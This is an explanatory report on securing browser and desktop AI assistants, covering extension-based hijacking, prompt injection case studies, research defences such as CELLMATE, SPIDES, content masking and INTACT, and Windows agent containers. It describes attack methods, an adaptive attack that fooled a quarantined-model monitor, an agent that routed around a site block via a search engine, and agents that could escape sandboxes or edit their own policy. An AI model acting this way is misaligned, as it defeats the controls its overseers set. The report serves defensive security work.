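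Edge's agent had separate "Think" and "Do" modes, which could in principle limit the damage from a bad command. But a timing fault let the extension supply its own prompt while the agent was switching modes and then restore the agent's ability to act. Microsoft fixed the fault on 2 July in version 150.0.4078.48.

The Edge flaw's rating of 4.2 looks low, given that the flaw let an attacker control an agent in a logged-in browser. The timing fault may have made the attack harder, which would lower the score. A single score is also a poor guide to the damage, which depends on which accounts the user has open and would be much greater for a payroll system than for a recipe site.

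Google fixed the flaw in the Chrome row about three weeks before it launched auto browse, which may be why the attack gave access to files and the camera but not to an agent. A similar flaw in the panel today could expose the agent as well.

*Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge*, from the French technology site Clubic, confirms that Google and Microsoft had fixed their flaws before Weizman published. Another Clubic article, *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*, says he informed all five vendors beforehand and describes the payments as rewards for flaws that the vendors had corrected. The evidence for the other three products is thinner because, as The Hacker News notes, those findings rest on Forever Security's own account.

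### Why a better-trained model does not help

In Weizman's technique, which he calls "prompt forcing", the attacker sends the agent a complete request through the channel meant for legitimate requests. An indirect prompt injection instead reaches the model inside content that it reads.

Zenity's demonstrations at the Black Hat conference were indirect prompt injections. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that a malicious calendar invitation was enough to take over a PC through Comet in about five seconds. The attacker needed no extension. In such an attack, the model receives both the user's request and the invitation, so better training could make it more likely to follow the request and ignore the invitation's instructions.

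The model may be unable to tell a forced prompt from one the user typed. Suppose the assistant receives "summarise my last five emails and send the summary to Sam". It should comply if the user typed this, but refuse if a coupon extension sent it. If the rest of the model's input is also the same in both cases, it will be equally likely to refuse in each, so training that made it refuse 90% of the extension's requests would also make it refuse 90% of the user's.

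Training can still help the model refuse requests that are harmful no matter who makes them. Claude's refusals to share an organisation's files stopped LayerX for a while. But an attacker can do a lot of damage with everyday requests, such as emailing a document, and a model that refused those would be useless to its owner.

Clubic explains that in the Gemini panel attack, the researchers' code sent Chrome the commands that the Gemini app normally sends, and Chrome carried them out. The commands did not pass through the model, so the attack would have worked even if the model never followed malicious instructions.

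### How much the extension requirement matters

ShadowPrompt only required the victim to visit a web page. The other attacks required a malicious extension already running in the victim's browser. Weizman reported no known use of BragJack by real attackers. Meng and colleagues remarked that a user with a malicious extension has bigger problems than prompt injection. An extension that can already read every page can steal an open email without an assistant's help.

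Extensions can steal chat data without hijacking a browser assistant. TechRadar's *This new malware campaign is stealing chat logs via Chrome extensions* describes two extensions, with about 900,000 users between them, that copied people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and sent them to the attackers every 30 minutes.

How much an attacker gains from the assistant depends on what the extension could already do. An extension with access to every site might gain local files, the camera, or an agent that can carry out a long task by itself. LayerX's extension gained much more, because it began with no special permissions and ended with access to Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. A user who checks permissions before installing an extension would have had little reason to suspect it.

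Getting a malicious extension into people's browsers is also not very difficult. Zargarov's *AiFrame* describes 30 extensions that posed as AI assistants and had more than 260,000 users. Google's extension store had marked several of them as "Featured". The extensions loaded much of their behaviour from the attackers' servers, so the attackers could change it after the store's review. Unit 42 reports that criminals have also bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and then sent malicious updates to existing users, so even a carefully chosen extension can become malicious after it is installed.

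These numbers are small compared with Chrome's billions of users, and only some of the people affected will have a browser assistant, so the risk to any one person from a hijacked assistant is probably low at present. The absence of known attacks is only moderately reassuring, though. A hijacked assistant uses its normal functions, and Xakep points out that this could make an attack harder for security software to detect.

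### What a sound repair requires

At a minimum, a browser assistant should accept messages only from a list of exact addresses, with test sites and old demonstrations removed. This would have stopped ShadowPrompt and the attack through Comet's test site, but not ClaudeBleed, in which the messages came from an allowed address.

To stop an attack like ClaudeBleed, the vendor must either keep other extensions' code out of the trusted page or stop accepting powerful commands from that page. Google makes the browser, so it can block extensions from changing the Gemini app inside the panel. Anthropic's extension runs in Google's browser and generally cannot keep other extensions off claude.ai. It would be safer for Anthropic to accept requests only through its own side panel, which other extensions cannot control. Anthropic's original plan to remove the part that received messages from the website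 would have blocked the method LayerX used.

If a website has to send something to the assistant, the developer can restrict what the message may contain, which applies least privilege to the message as well as to the assistant. Instead of arbitrary text, the demonstration for new users could have accepted only a number from one to five, which the extension would match to one of five prewritten examples. An attacker who took over the page could then have used that channel only to start a demonstration.

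LayerX recommends authentication tokens, such as signed requests, so that the extension can verify the sender. The signing key would have to be kept where other extensions cannot reach it. If the claude.ai page held the key, code that another extension had added to the page could probably copy it or get the page to sign a request.

LayerX also recommends tying each approval to a specific action and letting it work only once. If a user approves sending a rail ticket to Sam, the approval would cover only that file and that recipient. The switch to "Act without asking" needs at least as much protection as any single approval, since it approves every later action in advance. The approval request should also describe the action's real effect rather than repeat a button's label, because LayerX showed that an attacker can change the label.

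The commentary *Open Sesame!* goes further, arguing that approval requests cannot restore the isolation that vendors gave up when they put agents inside logged-in sessions. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's May patch, but it applies less well to forged commands in general. Koi Security confirmed that the exact address check stopped its attack, and Google repaired the panel without removing the assistant. Ordinary code can verify which program sent a message if the vendor designs the channel for it. Nobody has an equally reliable way to make a model ignore instructions in a web page, so vendors have less excuse for leaving a forged-command flaw open than for failing to block those instructions.

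SC Media reports that Google was the only one of five vendors to patch every flaw Zenity reported, while the others said they could not reproduce some flaws, already knew about them or did not think them worth fixing. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Weizman has since found related faults in the browsers built into coding assistants, and that two of the five products he tested, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's VS Code, still had no fix on 29 October.

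## Research designs that enforce limits in the browser rather than in the model

Unlike the forged commands in the previous section, injected text on a web page works only if a model follows it. Ordinary code that compares a web address with a list never treats the page's text as instructions. The code may have bugs and the list may be wrong, but an attacker cannot get past the check by rewording the injected text.

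Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIDES* that attackers have repeatedly defeated defences that rely on the model by adapting to them. Chrome combines fixed lists of sites with a critic that is itself a model. Several research designs from 2025 and 2026 leave more of the decision to code.

### Two models and a plan made in advance

Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that cannot act. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers as variables and gives the privileged model only the variable names.

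Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the landlord's latest email and send the summary to the user's work address. The privileged model plans to fetch the email as variable 1, have the quarantined model summarise it as variable 2, and send variable 2 to the work address. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may write a bad summary, but it cannot forward anything, and the privileged model never sees the instruction.

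The pattern protects the choice of actions better than the values used in them. If the user wants to pay an invoice, a hostile email can still supply the wrong account number. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by adding information-flow control. In this technique, which dates from the 1970s, code labels data by source and uses the labels to block forbidden flows. According to Meng and colleagues, CaMeL derives the sequence of steps and the permitted movements of data from trusted input. A rule could then require the user's approval before an account number from an email is used in a payment.

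These designs suit assistants that call named functions. "Send email" always sends an email, and the planner can choose it without reading any messages. But a browser assistant has to look at a page to find the right button, and the page mixes the site's own text with text from strangers. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that unless something separates the two, the planner must work without seeing the page.

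### CELLMATE: checking what the browser sends

CELLMATE, which Meng and colleagues published in December 2025, lets the agent click anywhere and checks the requests the browser sends to websites. They had first tried restricting the agent's actions directly. When they blocked an agent from navigating to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

A request has a more stable meaning than a click. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, one request always adds a key that gives its holder access to the account, whichever button or menu triggered it. CELLMATE relies on an "agent sitemap", a file in which the website's developers match each security-relevant request to a named action, such as "view cart" or "place order". The developers or another trusted party also write policies that allow, deny or set conditions on these actions.

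Suppose a user asks the agent to view their Amazon cart and check out if the total is no more than $50. A model that sees only this request predicts that the task needs amazon.com. It then receives Amazon's list of policies and picks the smallest sufficient set, which allows viewing the cart and placing an order up to a maximum amount. The model sets that maximum to $50. It has not read any web pages, so none has influenced its choices. The user can correct these choices in a dialog before approving them, and they stay fixed until the user changes them.

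A browser extension enforces the selected policies. If injected text tells the agent to add a gift card, the extension blocks the request because the policies do not allow changes to the cart. When the agent places the order, the extension checks the total against the $50 limit, so a $38 order goes through and an $83 order does not. Chrome's lists of permitted sites could not make this distinction, since they would treat Amazon as a single site where the agent may act.

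Even this simple policy takes some care to enforce. The order request does not contain the total, which appears only on the checkout page, and the browser discards that page before sending the order. The extension therefore has to copy the total beforehand and keep it up to date. If the agent doubles the quantity of a $30 item and checks out immediately, the page may still show $30 for an order that costs $60. CELLMATE slows down rapid actions to give the page time to update. A hijacked agent could also spend $98 by placing two $49 orders, so the policy can limit the number of orders.

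Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Each of three models chose exactly the right policies for at least 94% of the tasks in each category. The models were less reliable when they also had to fill in values such as a spending limit, getting 81% to 97% of 32 shopping tasks fully correct. In one error, the user wanted a sofa under $300 added to a wishlist, but the model granted permission to put it in the shopping cart.

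To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely. They wrote 12 scripts that attacked GitLab directly, for example by deleting a project or creating an access token. The active policy allowed only reading and writing issues, which are problem reports and requests, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts. The attacks came from a benchmark called WASP. The researchers left out WASP's other nine attacker goals, which involve Reddit and are mainly phishing and harassment, because posting a comment is a legitimate action there and only its content is harmful. The result confirms that the extension enforces its policy, but the test did not cover attacks that the policy permits.

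CELLMATE's checks added little delay. A sequence of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without them, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries. That is an increase of 7.25% to 15%, or less than a fifth of a second per page, which few users would notice while waiting for a model to choose each step.

CELLMATE does not check WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates, and it adds no protection for actions missing from the sitemap. It also relies on something else, such as an operating-system container, to stop the agent from reading local files or changing browser settings. Users lose some convenience, because a request to "purchase a coffee maker" gets no permissions until they name a shop.

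### SPIDES: tracking what influenced an action

SPIDES, from October 2026, applies information-flow control to the browser to determine whether hostile text led to a request, which CELLMATE does not record. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the elements of their pages. An integrity label marks content as trusted or untrusted, and a reader label lists the sites that may receive the content. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public, on the assumption that the user has no accounts there.

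The model's context, meaning everything it has read during the task, also has two labels, which start as trusted and public. SPIDES hides from the model any content that would make either label stricter. Zverev and colleagues give the example of a shop page that shows earbuds for £79, a saved payment card, and a review that contains an instruction to email a stranger. The model sees the earbuds and the price, but numbered variables replace the review and the card.

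The model can pass a variable to a quarantined model, whose answer is also hidden, or request the variable's contents. Reading the card narrows the context's reader label to the user and the shop, while reading the review makes the context untrusted. The labels never loosen again, so reading one hostile review affects the rest of the task.

SPIDES then applies rules to each action:

- On a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, the agent may click, open pages and submit forms only if neither its context nor the action's input contains untrusted data.
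- Typing without submitting, and most actions on untrusted sites, must meet either that condition or a second one, that the target site is a permitted reader of the data. If *R*<sub>c</sub> is the set of permitted readers for the context and *R*<sub>i</sub> the set for the input, the target must belong to *R*<sub>c</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>i</sub>.
- SPIDES always allows the agent to read the browser's state and never allows it to run its own code in the browser.

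If an action breaks one of the first two rules, SPIDES prompts the user. In the earlier supermarket example, an attack that made the agent post the user's address in a public review would trigger this prompt, even though both pages are on the same site.

The second rule lets a model that has read nothing untrusted type the card number into any site, because no attacker can have influenced the decision. A model that confuses two of the user's trusted sites could then give one of them a card number meant for the other. SPIDES protects much less against an assistant's own mistakes than against manipulation.

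Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 websites they built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In the 50 attacks that relied on injected instructions, whenever the instructions reached the acting model, the researchers replaced its response with the attacker's chosen actions. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five models. This result assumes an ideal user who rejects every approval request caused by an attack, but real users would sometimes approve one. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task.

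The cost in completed tasks depended on the model. The percentages below combine the published results for tasks that did and did not depend on untrusted or private data:

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

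Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because its provider's safety filters had been blocking tasks whose attachments contained passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES hid some of that material, so the filters intervened less often. The drop of 5 to 11 percentage points for the first three models is a better guide to how much hiding information hurts performance. Estimated model fees also rose, from $0.17–$0.66 per task to $0.37–$1.42.

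### Masking strangers' text or separating page elements

In July 2026, Nikolić and colleagues published a content-masking design that also replaces untrusted parts of a page with placeholders, but never reveals the original content to the acting model. The acting model can query a quarantined model about a placeholder, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An instruction to visit a hostile site cannot reach the acting model because it does not fit any of these formats.

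However, hostile text can still supply a false answer. If the agent asks whether a problem report is marked critical, the text can change the answer from no to yes, and the agent may then act on the wrong report. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, masking blocked every injected instruction, but attacks that supplied false data succeeded in 43% to 63% of runs. Only six of the 56 attacks did this, so the exact rate is uncertain.

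Masking preserved the task completion rate on ten websites that Nikolić and colleagues built, but raised the cost to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the usual amount. On GitLab, the agent failed some tasks that needed a stranger's actual words, such as identifying which feature someone had requested. It could complete them when the user was allowed to approve text from the quarantined model.

Iqbal argues that labels like these miss a lot of content from other companies. When an advertiser's script writes a button into a shop's page, the browser treats the button as the shop's own. On 1,270 real pages, this standard way of attributing elements missed 58.7% of those that outside parties had created or changed. His design, INTACT (published in October 2026), records which script made each change and needs no labels from the website.

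INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, and the model decides whether the task needs it. Any action the model proposes applies only to that element, and the harness checks that the element supports the action. Iqbal gives the example of a user who wants to open Insurer A's quote on a page of insurance quotes. A note on the page tells AI assistants to open Insurer B's instead. A conventional agent followed the note, but INTACT opened only Insurer A's quote, because the note was not clickable and could not affect the decision about Insurer B's link.

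Iqbal inserted attacks into 1,091 pages and instructed the model to follow them. A conventional planner complied in 73.1% of cases. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led to a proposed action, and each of those actions would at most have triggered a request for the user's consent.

This isolation prevents the model from comparing elements, so it cannot pick the cheapest of five trains listed separately. Planning took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, although Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds. He also reports that isolation reduced functionality on 3.7% of tasks. That figure is tentative because it counts only tasks on which an AI model judged the conventional plan adequate and INTACT's plan inadequate. The same model had produced both plans, and nobody executed them.

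| Design | What it guarantees if its assumptions hold | What it leaves open | Who describes the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| CELLMATE | The agent sends no mapped request outside the chosen policy | Harmful use of a permitted request | Website developers or a trusted third party |
| SPIDES | Untrusted text cannot influence an action on a trusted site without approval | The model's own mistakes and careless approvals | Website operators, with a list of trusted sites from the user |
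| Content masking | Strangers' instructions do not reach the acting model | False answers in a permitted format | Website operators, or a model that infers the labels |
| INTACT | An element's text cannot cause an action on another element | Strangers' text that the site itself delivers, and attacks across several pages | Code that runs in the browser |

INTACT does not fully protect against text written by strangers, because it trusts whatever the site's own server sends. A link in a user's comment would count as the site's own, so the agent could click it without consent. SPIDES and content masking treat such comments as untrusted if the site labels them.

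All four designs trust the user's request. If a malicious extension forges the request, the system will apply its limits to the wrong task, although CELLMATE's dialog would give the user a chance to notice.

### WebMCP: tools supplied by the page

WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a web page offer named tools to an assistant. A rail site could provide a tool called "book ticket" that takes a date, a time and two stations, so the assistant would no longer need to find and click the right buttons. The host would also have a much clearer command to check.

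The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, is drafting WebMCP. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a version dated 17 June 2026 and in late August described the proposal as still in its "formative drafting stages".

They found that the draft gives a page's tools too little protection from other scripts on the same page. A shop's own code, its adverts and its visitor-tracking scripts often share one origin. Under the draft, any of them can remove the shop's checkout tool or replace it with a malicious one with the same name.

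WebMCP-Phalanx, a proposed defence, gives each tool an owner. The script that registers a tool receives an unforgeable handle, which it must present to change or remove the tool. The handle is a capability in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. Removal and replacement attacks succeeded in all 20 attempts without the handles and in none of 20 with them.

Ownership does not establish who wrote the script. If a hostile advert registers a tool called "checkout" before the shop does, the advert gets its own valid handle. Lee and colleagues say the standard would need a reliable way for browsers to identify individual scripts and a way for sites to declare which scripts they trust.

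The second part of the design uses two models. A quarantined model inspects the tools' descriptions and results for hidden instructions, and a privileged model calls the tools. Without a defence, 69 of 80 attacks through tool descriptions succeeded, and the full system blocked all 80. For attacks through the results that tools return, successes fell from 42 of 80 to 2. In both cases, the privileged model called a hostile tool before the inspection was complete, because the tool's name suited the task.

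This arrangement gives a weaker guarantee than Willison's because the privileged model reads text that the quarantined model has approved, so the protection depends on a model's judgement. When Lee and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the quarantined model's instructions and could see which attempts worked, 15 of 16 attacks succeeded, typically after a single rewrite. The attacker moved the bait from the tool's description to its name.

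The 80 blocked attacks are weak evidence that the design would stop a determined attacker. Even if they were independent samples of future attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. They were also fixed examples of known techniques, and the adaptive test shows how quickly the result can change. Sample size matters less for the ownership check, since the same code should give the same answer each time. The bigger uncertainty is that Lee and colleagues imitated the browser's part in JavaScript, and a real implementation could have different flaws.

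Tests of the other designs have a similar weakness, because the people who built each defence also chose the attacks and often built the websites. Content masking blocked every attack in its developers' security tests. The developers had described the risk of false answers, but the success rates came from the later SPIDES benchmark. Independent attackers would probably find more problems, especially on websites with incomplete labels.

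### Who writes the policies and labels?

CELLMATE needs a map of each website's requests, while SPIDES and content masking need labels on the website's pages. If websites do not supply these maps and labels, the guarantees apply to very little of the web.

Meng and colleagues argue that developers know their own sites and have a reason to protect their users. They compare writing a site's policy to writing technical documentation, and suggest that volunteers or companies could maintain policies for sites that don't, much as volunteers maintain lists for ad blockers. They wrote a 51-entry sitemap for GitLab by hand. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to label the untrusted parts of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. They note that about 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, so fairly few organisations could cover much of what people do online.

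Iqbal doubts that websites will do this, since they have adopted even established security measures slowly and incompletely. He also points out that an operator cannot label everything in advance, because outside scripts add and change elements after the page loads. This objection is strongest for pages full of adverts and weaker for banks, which can keep most outside scripts off their account pages.

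A site's interests may also differ from the user's. A shop has good reason to stop strangers from hijacking its customers' assistants, but less reason to mark its own sponsored listings as untrusted or to offer a policy that limits spending. A company or user who wanted stricter rules could get them from a third party, but the third party would have to update them each time the site was redesigned.

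A model can supply missing labels, with some loss of reliability. Nikolić and colleagues gave a model the structure of each page with the text removed, so that injected instructions could not affect it. The elements it wrongly left visible made up 5.8% of the groups compared on Booking.com, 8.5% on GitLab and none on Reddit. According to Iqbal, a single mislabelled element raised the success rate of attacks on the masking design from 0% to 6%.

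### Harm within the permitted scope

Even a correct policy can permit a harmful action. For example, an agent allowed to read and write GitLab issues could copy a confidential issue into a public one. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that CELLMATE does not examine the content of a permitted comment, and say that preventing such misuse would take finer policies or additional defences.

A finer policy helps when its author has foreseen the problem. In the earlier lasagne example, a £60 spending limit would block a £200 order, but not six £8 bottles of truffle oil recommended by a dishonest commenter. The author could limit the number of bottles, but the commenter could then recommend an overpriced cheese.

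SPIDES does not need to know in advance which product a comment might recommend. If the recipe site labels its comments as untrusted, the model does not see the recommendation unless it requests it. After reading the comment, the model needs the user's approval to add anything to the basket. This works well when the comments are irrelevant to the task, but less well when the user has asked the agent to answer them, since every reply may then need approval.

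INTACT would interrupt users less often because it requires consent only for actions on a third party's element. In Iqbal's tests, 979 of 1,091 ordinary tasks involved no such action. But this rule would not catch the truffle oil if the recipe site's own server delivered the comment.

People may read each request more carefully if they are interrupted less often, but the request also has to contain the relevant fact. "Add truffle oil to basket?" looks harmless to someone who is making lasagne. SPIDES tracks whether untrusted text may have influenced the choice, so it could include that in the request. CELLMATE does not track this and could show only the item and the price.

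## Windows: separate accounts and containers for assistants

CELLMATE, SPIDES and similar designs limit what an agent does through a browser. An assistant on a desktop computer can also open files and run commands directly, so the operating system has to impose the limits. Microsoft has tried two approaches on Windows 11. The agent workspace gives an assistant a separate account from the user's. Microsoft Execution Containers let a developer list the files and network destinations that a program may use.

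### Why a program gets the user's access

When a person signs in, Windows creates an access token that identifies the person's account and its groups. Windows normally gives a copy of this token to each program the person starts. Every file has an access control list that names the accounts allowed to read or change it, and Windows compares the token with this list when a program opens the file.

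This check establishes which user's account a program runs under, but not the program's purpose, so a photo viewer can open the same user's tax return. This is the same ambient authority as with logged-in websites, but over files. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that if an agent starts PowerShell (a Windows tool for running typed commands) or a Python script, the new program also has the user's access unless another control restricts it.

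The arrangement is tolerable for a photo viewer because its developer decided in advance what it would do. But an agent often writes new commands for each task, and text in a document it read may have influenced them.

### The agent workspace

In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* announced the agent workspace and Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in the user's apps. In November, both began to reach Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows.

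Each agent gets a standard account without administrator rights and works in a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The user can keep writing a letter while the agent clicks through a spreadsheet out of sight. Because Windows treats the agent as another user, early versions warned people shutting down their computers that someone else was still using the PC.

The agent's token belongs to a different account, so the access control lists on the user's private files deny the agent access by default. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) says that an agent can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The rest of the user's profile remains mostly inaccessible. Browsers usually keep their cookies there, so a browser opened in the workspace should start without the user's logins, much like the logged-out mode in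 Atlas.

Those six folders hold most of what many people keep on a computer. At first, switching on the feature let agents read and change files in all six, and the user could withdraw that access only by switching the feature off. From December 2025, preview versions asked for consent and let the user choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent. Each choice still covers all six folders, so a user who lets an agent sort holiday photos also gives it access to tax returns stored in Documents. That falls well short of Microsoft's own principle that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound".

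The agent can also open any folder that all accounts on the computer can open, and any app installed for all users. Connectors, small programs that give an agent access to an app's data or a system tool, run inside the workspace by default and need the user's permission.

The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. The setting applies to everyone who uses the computer, so a parent who turns it on to try Copilot Actions also enables it for the children's accounts.

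Microsoft warned that models may produce unexpected outputs and that indirect prompt injection could let attackers steal data or install malware. A separate account limits which files an agent can damage if it follows injected instructions, but does not make it less likely to follow them. The documentation lists controls for files, apps and connectors but none for network connections, so a hijacked agent with access to the Documents folder might still upload its contents.

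Microsoft promised to defend the workspace's boundaries under its usual rules for security fixes. An escape from the workspace is therefore a flaw for Microsoft to repair, but misuse of the six shared folders usually would not be, because the workspace is designed to allow access to them.

### A policy that the agent cannot edit

Microsoft previewed Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June 2026 and released the finished version on 7 October. The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, argues that an agent "cannot be its own security authority". The developer or the company's IT department writes a policy, and the operating system enforces it whatever the model does.

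The policy is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. An example policy that Microsoft published with the preview lets a short Python program read the computer's developer tools and read and write temporary files. It blocks network access and gives the program 30 seconds to finish. A policy can also restrict the clipboard and the display.

MXC does not do the isolating itself. It translates the policy into restrictions that the operating system already offers, and the same policy format works on Windows, macOS and Linux. The protection therefore depends on the container the developer chooses. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* lists four types in the October release:

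| Container | What separates the agent from the user | Main components that have to work correctly, besides MXC |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A restricted identity inside the user's own session | The Windows kernel and its file permissions |
| Session | A separate account, desktop and clipboard | The Windows kernel and the service that creates accounts and shares folders |
| Linux | A Linux container inside a virtual machine | The hypervisor, the Linux kernel and the Windows service that connects them |
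| Micro-virtual machine (experimental) | A small virtual machine for the task | The hypervisor and the code that passes data in and out |

The last column lists each container's trusted computing base, meaning the components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to memory, files and devices. A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own kernel, and isolates them from each other.

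### How a process container starts

In *MXC Internals*, Holmwood (2026) traced the steps through the preview's source code. On Windows, the usual process container uses AppContainer, an existing Windows mechanism. MXC registers an identity for the container, which starts with almost no access even though the program runs in the user's session. MXC then gives that identity access to the folders listed in the policy. If the policy restricts network traffic, MXC can add firewall rules that apply only to that identity.

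MXC creates the program in a suspended state, attaches the clipboard and display limits, and only then lets it run, so it never runs without them. It also gives the program a fresh set of environment variables. Programs usually inherit these settings from whatever started them, and developers often keep passwords for online services in them.

How MXC grants access to folders depends on the version of Windows. Newer versions have a function that accepts the whole policy at once. Without it, MXC may have to edit the access control lists on the user's real files and undo the edits afterwards. If the computer crashed before MXC undid them, an entry could remain. A later container with the same name would have the same identity and could use that entry, so MXC records its changes and removes any leftovers the next time it starts. According to the technical notes page *Microsoft eXecution Container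 (MXC)*, the October version still makes such temporary edits on some computers to block files that a policy forbids.

### Accounts and virtual machines

A session container works much like the agent workspace. Windows creates a separate account for the agent, which by default cannot reach the user's profile, personal settings or stored secrets. The developer has to share each folder the agent needs.

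Sharing is easy to get wrong because sharing a folder also shares everything inside it. Holmwood found a filter in the preview that silently dropped requests to share an entire drive, the Windows folder or the folder that holds every user's files. In a comment, Microsoft's engineers described the filter as an emergency measure until they could fix Windows itself. They also listed ways around it, such as using a shortened form of a folder's name. The person writing the policy would have to use such a spelling deliberately, so the danger came mainly from careless or hostile developers rather than the contained agent.

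Process and session containers share the Windows kernel with the user's other programs, so a flaw in the kernel could let an agent escape from either. To escape a virtual machine, a program would usually have to get past that machine's own defences and then the hypervisor. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explained that Microsoft wanted this stronger separation because researchers were finding that language models were getting better at escaping sandboxes (restricted environments such as these containers).

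MXC uses the process container by default, and its micro-virtual machines are still experimental. That default makes sense for a coding agent that runs hundreds of short commands and needs the programs already installed on the computer. Micro-virtual machines may add little delay and use little memory, though. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* reports that, according to MXC's documentation, one of the two experimental versions starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 MB of memory. Ten running at once would need about 1 GB, which many developers' laptops could spare.

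### The coding agent and the production server

*Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to edit the repository, the folder with the site's code and its history. It may also need to read the configuration of the production server, the machine that serves the live site, to understand how the site runs. It does not need to change that configuration, but might do so if that seemed the quickest way to finish.

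| Resource | Read | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Website repository | Yes | Yes |
| Development tools | Yes | No |
| Production server configuration | Yes | No |
| The user's personal documents and everything else | No | No |

The announcement says only that the agent needs access to the tools, and the "No" in that row is the stricter choice. The setting in the production configuration row protects against well-meaning mistakes as well as attacks.

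Developers rarely know in advance which entries a policy needs, and a build may fail because it needs a file that nobody listed. MXC therefore has three modes, which Clubic and Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) describe in the same terms. Enforcement mode blocks anything outside the policy. Learning mode blocks the same operations and records each refusal in a report, so the developer can see what the agent was missing. Permissive mode allows the operations and records them.

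If the agent tries to overwrite the production configuration, the attempt fails in enforcement and learning modes. In permissive mode, the agent can change the file unless the user's own permissions or another Windows control prevents it. The developer can read about the change afterwards. Permissive mode is therefore suitable for a trusted tool on a test machine, but not for an agent that may have read a hostile web page.

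Developers also need to use judgement when reading the reports. If an agent tried to open the user's email folder during the test, the log would list that attempt alongside the missing build file. A developer who added every refused item to the policy would then give the agent access to everything it had tried to reach, including the email folder.

### Harmful code in a permitted folder

The table cannot stop the agent from writing something harmful in the repository, because the agent is supposed to write there. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes this problem for its coding agent, Codex. The agent could alter a locally installed copy of Prettier, a tool that tidies the layout of code. Many editors run Prettier whenever the user saves a file. In those editors, the next save would run the altered copy outside the sandbox with the user's access.

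The website example has a similar weakness. Suppose the repository contains a script that a developer runs to publish the site. The agent adds a line that changes the production configuration, and MXC allows the edit because the script is in the repository. The developer becomes the confused deputy a day later, when they run the script under their own account, outside any container, and it changes the configuration.

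Narrower permissions can protect some of these files. By default, Codex lets the agent write anywhere in the project except two folders. One can hold scripts that Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, runs automatically. The other can hold Codex's own settings. An MXC policy could likewise try to make the deployment script read-only. But almost every file in a website's repository is code that somebody will eventually run, so a policy that protected all of them would leave the agent almost nothing to edit.

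Someone therefore has to review the agent's changes before running them, including any that Git doesn't list. OpenAI points out that Git often ignores the folder where Prettier is installed, so the altered copy might not appear in Git's list of changes.

Permission to read the production configuration carries a different risk, since such files often contain passwords. MXC can hide a whole file, but *Five Boundaries, Four Isolations*, a wal.sh research note on MXC, found no way for it to let an agent use a secret without seeing it. Once the agent has read a database password, the password's safety depends on where the agent can send it.

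Blocking all network access would stop a direct upload, but it would also stop the build from downloading the packages it needs. The developer could permit one site that hosts packages. According to wal.sh, however, MXC's own rules on Windows can specify numerical network addresses but not site names. To filter by site name, the app's developer has to run a proxy, a separate program that relays the traffic and checks its destination. The agent could still upload the password to the package site if that site accepts uploads.

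### The part of the assistant outside the container

*Microsoft Execution Containers* says that developers can contain the code a model generates, a plugin, the harness or the entire agent. These choices give very different protection. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session, while its commands can run in containers. GitHub Copilot's command-line assistant adopted process containers during the preview to restrict the code it generates and runs.

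In this arrangement, the harness keeps the user's full access. It receives the model's output, starts a container and runs the command there. A bug in the harness could send a command to an ordinary PowerShell window instead, where MXC would not restrict it.

Some assistants also edit files through functions in the harness, without starting a separate program. Making such a function check the policy before opening a file would stop many mistakes, but it would not be a security boundary in the sense used so far, because the harness would be enforcing a rule on itself. To get the operating system's protection, the developer would have to move the function into the container too.

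The harness or another program outside the container also has to keep the policy where the agent cannot change it. If the policy file were in the website repository, the agent could edit one line to give itself access to the production configuration, and the new rule might take effect the next time a container started. OpenAI made Codex's settings folder read-only for much the same reason.

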